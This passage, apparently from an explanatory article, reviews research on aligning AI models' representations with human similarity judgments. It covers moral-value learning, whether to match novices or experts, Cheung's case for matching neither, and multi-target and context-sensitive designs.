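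The researchers then tested the idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained similarities from each of 20 language models and gave them to a simple learning program. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten available actions and received a score based on people's ratings. The researchers held back half of the actions to test whether the program could apply what it had learned.

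Programs with more human-like similarities chose fewer immoral actions while learning and did better on the new actions. The pattern was similar for ten ratings, including honesty and fairness, except that a closer match gave no statistically significant benefit on new actions when the program had to learn how difficult the actions were. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities.

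They also tried a score unrelated to values, the number of characters in the description. As one would expect, human similarities were not the best choice for learning that score. In simulations with deliberately corrupted similarities, a poor enough match was worse than ignoring similarity altogether.

This is good evidence that the right similarities make values easier to learn, at least in a simple setting. But people may judge two actions alike partly because both are wrong, so the similarity judgments may already contain some of the values. The program also learned from averaged ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would learn the values of one unusual person.

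### Whose judgments these are

In one of the newest follow-ups, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used the same 4.70 million human odd-one-out choices to retrain models that handle both pictures and text. For each triplet, they removed the 66 dimensions behind people's choices one at a time to find which mattered most. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and the retrained models learned to give both the explanation and the answer.

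The largest model's agreement with people rose only from 55.4% to 56.2%, while two smaller models gained 3.4 and 4.7 percentage points. The largest model's score also rose from 53.2% to 57.6% on MMMU, a test that covers many academic subjects, but fell from 87.4% to 83.9% on MMBench, a more general test. E and colleagues call this loss a slight alignment tax. The training also included ordinary picture-and-text tasks, so the human judgments may not have caused all of these changes.

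These models learned to write reasons that the participants never gave. The researchers inferred one dimension for each choice, though people may have used several. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model sometimes added factual errors or far-fetched associations.

| Study | Who supplied the judgments | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Sucholutsky and Griffiths | About 1,200 participants | Pictures of animals, cars, fruit, furniture, vegetables and a mixture |
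| Muttenthaler and colleagues (AligNet) | 12,340 online participants for training, 473 people for the new test | Everyday objects and other photographs |
| Wynn and colleagues | English-speaking internet users in the US | 50 actions |
| E and colleagues | The same 12,340 online participants | Everyday objects |

None of these studies reports recruiting domain experts. Sucholutsky and Griffiths took their six sets of pictures from *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), and a mechanic or a botanist might well have grouped some of the pictures differently. The gains from matching "humans" therefore come mostly from matching people chosen without regard to expertise, on things nearly everyone can recognise.

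### The case for matching novices

Most people who use a model are novices in most subjects. They will find a model easier to follow if it groups things as they do, whether they are searching a photo collection or asking why a program flagged a picture. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) supports this with a comparison of six vision models. How easily people could interpret a model correlated strongly with how well it matched people's judgments about broad categories, but not significantly with its performance. With only six models, some other difference between them could explain the result.

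Matching ordinary people's judgments can also improve a model's performance. Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's judgments of picture similarity, and the models became better at counting objects, finding a particular object and marking its outline, according to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025).

The main objection to matching novices is that their judgments may leave out distinctions that matter. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, show that a model needs little detail to match these judgments. They trained networks to sort photographs into as few as eight broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. These networks matched novices' odd-one-out judgments better than every other model tested, including much larger ones. The eight-class network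 did better than the 1,000-class network on 82% of objects.

Even training on eight classes built from three simple distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) gave a better match than training on 1,000 classes. This training does not reward a network for separating a robin from a sparrow if both are in the same class. Mehta and Bonner accept that people's ability to recognise fine categories must require further learning. A developer who chose the model that best matched the crowd could therefore pick one that is worse at telling birds apart.

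Preserving neighbours reduces this problem but may not remove it. In the 2023 experiment, two versions of CLIP trained on larger collections of pictures did slightly worse on two of the most detailed tests after the neighbour-preserving transformation.

Some distinctions may also be missing from both the original model and the judgments. If a novice puts both problems about the man on the rope in one pile, that judgment doesn't help a model learn that one is solved with forces and the other with energy. With a high enough λ, training could even erase that distinction from a model that had already learned it.

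### The case for matching experts

Experts' distinctions have usually had to pass some kind of test. Physicists separate problems about forces from problems about energy because the principles lead to correct predictions, such as how far a falling block compresses a spring. Training a model towards their groupings would encourage it to keep that distinction, and might also make its mistakes easier for physicists to spot.

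None of the training studies in the table tested this case, so it rests on what we know about experts. One reason is the time experts would need. If each judgment took an expert five seconds, 4.70 million of them would take about 6,500 hours. A narrower subject would need far fewer judgments. Fifty physics problems make 19,600 different triplets, which ten physicists could split between them and finish in about 16 hours each, at 30 seconds per triplet. AligNet's approach might then extend their answers to new problems, provided that the teacher model already represents the relevant principles.

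The developer still has to decide which experts to ask, since tree experts with different jobs grouped the same species differently. The training procedure can't make that decision. If a developer collects landscapers' judgments and calls them expert judgments, a low mismatch between the model and those judgments will look like success even when the model's users are tracing a disease of maples and need the species grouped differently.

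Another objection is that experts' habits could hold a model back. If developers in 2015 had trained a Go program to match professionals' representations, they might have discouraged whatever led to Move 37. The strength of this effect depends on λ, because the mismatch term penalises differences from experts but doesn't rule them out. Suppose that in the toy example the task favours the crossed grouping and the target group is experts. The model's correlation with the crossed grouping would still be 0.94 with λ at 1/3, but it would fall to −0.19 with λ at 3, meaning the model would have mostly lost the useful grouping.

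A model that shares experts' concepts can still outperform the experts. AlphaZero represents many human chess concepts, yet it plays far better than any person, partly because it searches through many more positions.

### The case for matching neither

Brian Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, argues that developers should judge advanced AI by its results and stop expecting it to represent things as people do. He accepts that resemblance to people is a useful sign of competence while a model is below human level. A robot that walks like a person, for example, is probably walking well. But he thinks that above human level, forcing a model to process information as people do would limit it to human performance.

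Cheung's main example is AlphaGo's Move 37. He wants developers to measure progress by inventions, cures and discoveries, even if a model reaches them by logic that people find alien. He makes an exception for research on the brain, where a model that resembles the brain can be valuable even if it is less capable.

AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and this early training didn't stop it from later playing a move that people would almost never have chosen. A developer who had kept penalising unusual moves would have lost something, so the example is a better argument against a permanently high λ than against ever using human judgments.

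Cheung's proposal means setting λ to 0, so a model can still use human concepts where they help. Making a model differ from people on purpose is a separate approach, and the 2023 experiment with deliberately non-human choices suggests that it has no benefit.

The proposal also assumes that people can check the outcomes. They can check a computer-checked proof or a finished game of Go, but not many plans and recommendations before someone acts on them. Someone must also still choose whose judgment to use when the outcome is partly a matter of opinion, as with business proposals, or of values, as with which inventions and discoveries are worth having. Wynn and colleagues argue that non-human representations may be better for some tasks, but that learning human values is tied to learning things in a human way.

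### Designs with more than one target

A developer may not have to choose a single grouping for the whole model. For example, a model could represent each physics problem with two numbers. The first would be 1 for an incline and −1 for a spring, and the second would be 1 for energy and −1 for forces.

| Problem | Object | Principle | Object × principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
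| C | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Separate translation layers could show novices the object and experts the principle, while the model continued to use both. Training these layers wouldn't change the model, so providing either group's view wouldn't reduce its performance.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) fitted a linear transformation of models' representations to people's odd-one-out choices. This substantially improved the match on new pictures and on two other collections of human judgments. Making ImageNet classifiers larger did not consistently help. The improvement from a linear transformation suggests that the models already contained much of the information behind people's choices but arranged it differently.

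A linear layer can't recover the crossed grouping, though, because that grouping depends on the product in the last column, and no weighted sum of the object and the principle gives A and D one value and B and C another. Neither novices' nor experts' groupings could be recovered from a model that kept only the product. Flexible layers could combine features in more ways, but Avitan and Golan's tests showed that flexible fitting can make quite different models look alike.

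Another design trains part of the representation to match people and leaves the rest free. In the physics example, the object and the principle could go in the matched part and the product in the free part. The 2023 transformation that preserved neighbours did something similar without a strict division. In one model, the ten directions along which pictures varied most came to resemble the version fitted to people's choices, while the other 758 stayed closer to the original. That may be why the model arranged broad categories more as people do and kept its finer detail. People overseeing a model with this design might inspect the matched part when the free part determines the answer.

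Different groups need separate layers or separate versions of the model. Adding mismatch terms for several groups to the same representation would not solve the problem. With equal weights for novices and experts, the terms would pull the model towards the average of the two, which is the grouping that correlates at −1 with the crossed model.

*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) tested separate versions of a model for individuals, though not for novices and experts. The researchers started with models that predict a person's brain activity from a picture. They fine-tuned one version on pooled similarity judgments and another on that person's own. Agreement with the person's judgments rose by an average of 119% with the pooled version and 190% with the personal one. Accuracy at predicting brain activity fell by 7.1% with the pooled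 version and 9.2% with the personal one, but the size of the drop varied a lot between people.

A model can also change how similar it rates two things depending on the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tested this with judgments in which people compared pictures with a reference picture. The researchers kept one representation of each picture and trained a small network to reweight its features according to the reference. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When the reference was a deer, both people and the model with context picked the canoe.

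This design improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version without context. It also helped models that AligNet had already retrained, so a single human-like arrangement had not captured everything in people's judgments. A developer could try using the purpose of the task or the user's expertise as the context, although the experiment tested only pictures. Even with that context, the model couldn't reproduce the fishermen's one-way judgments about disease.
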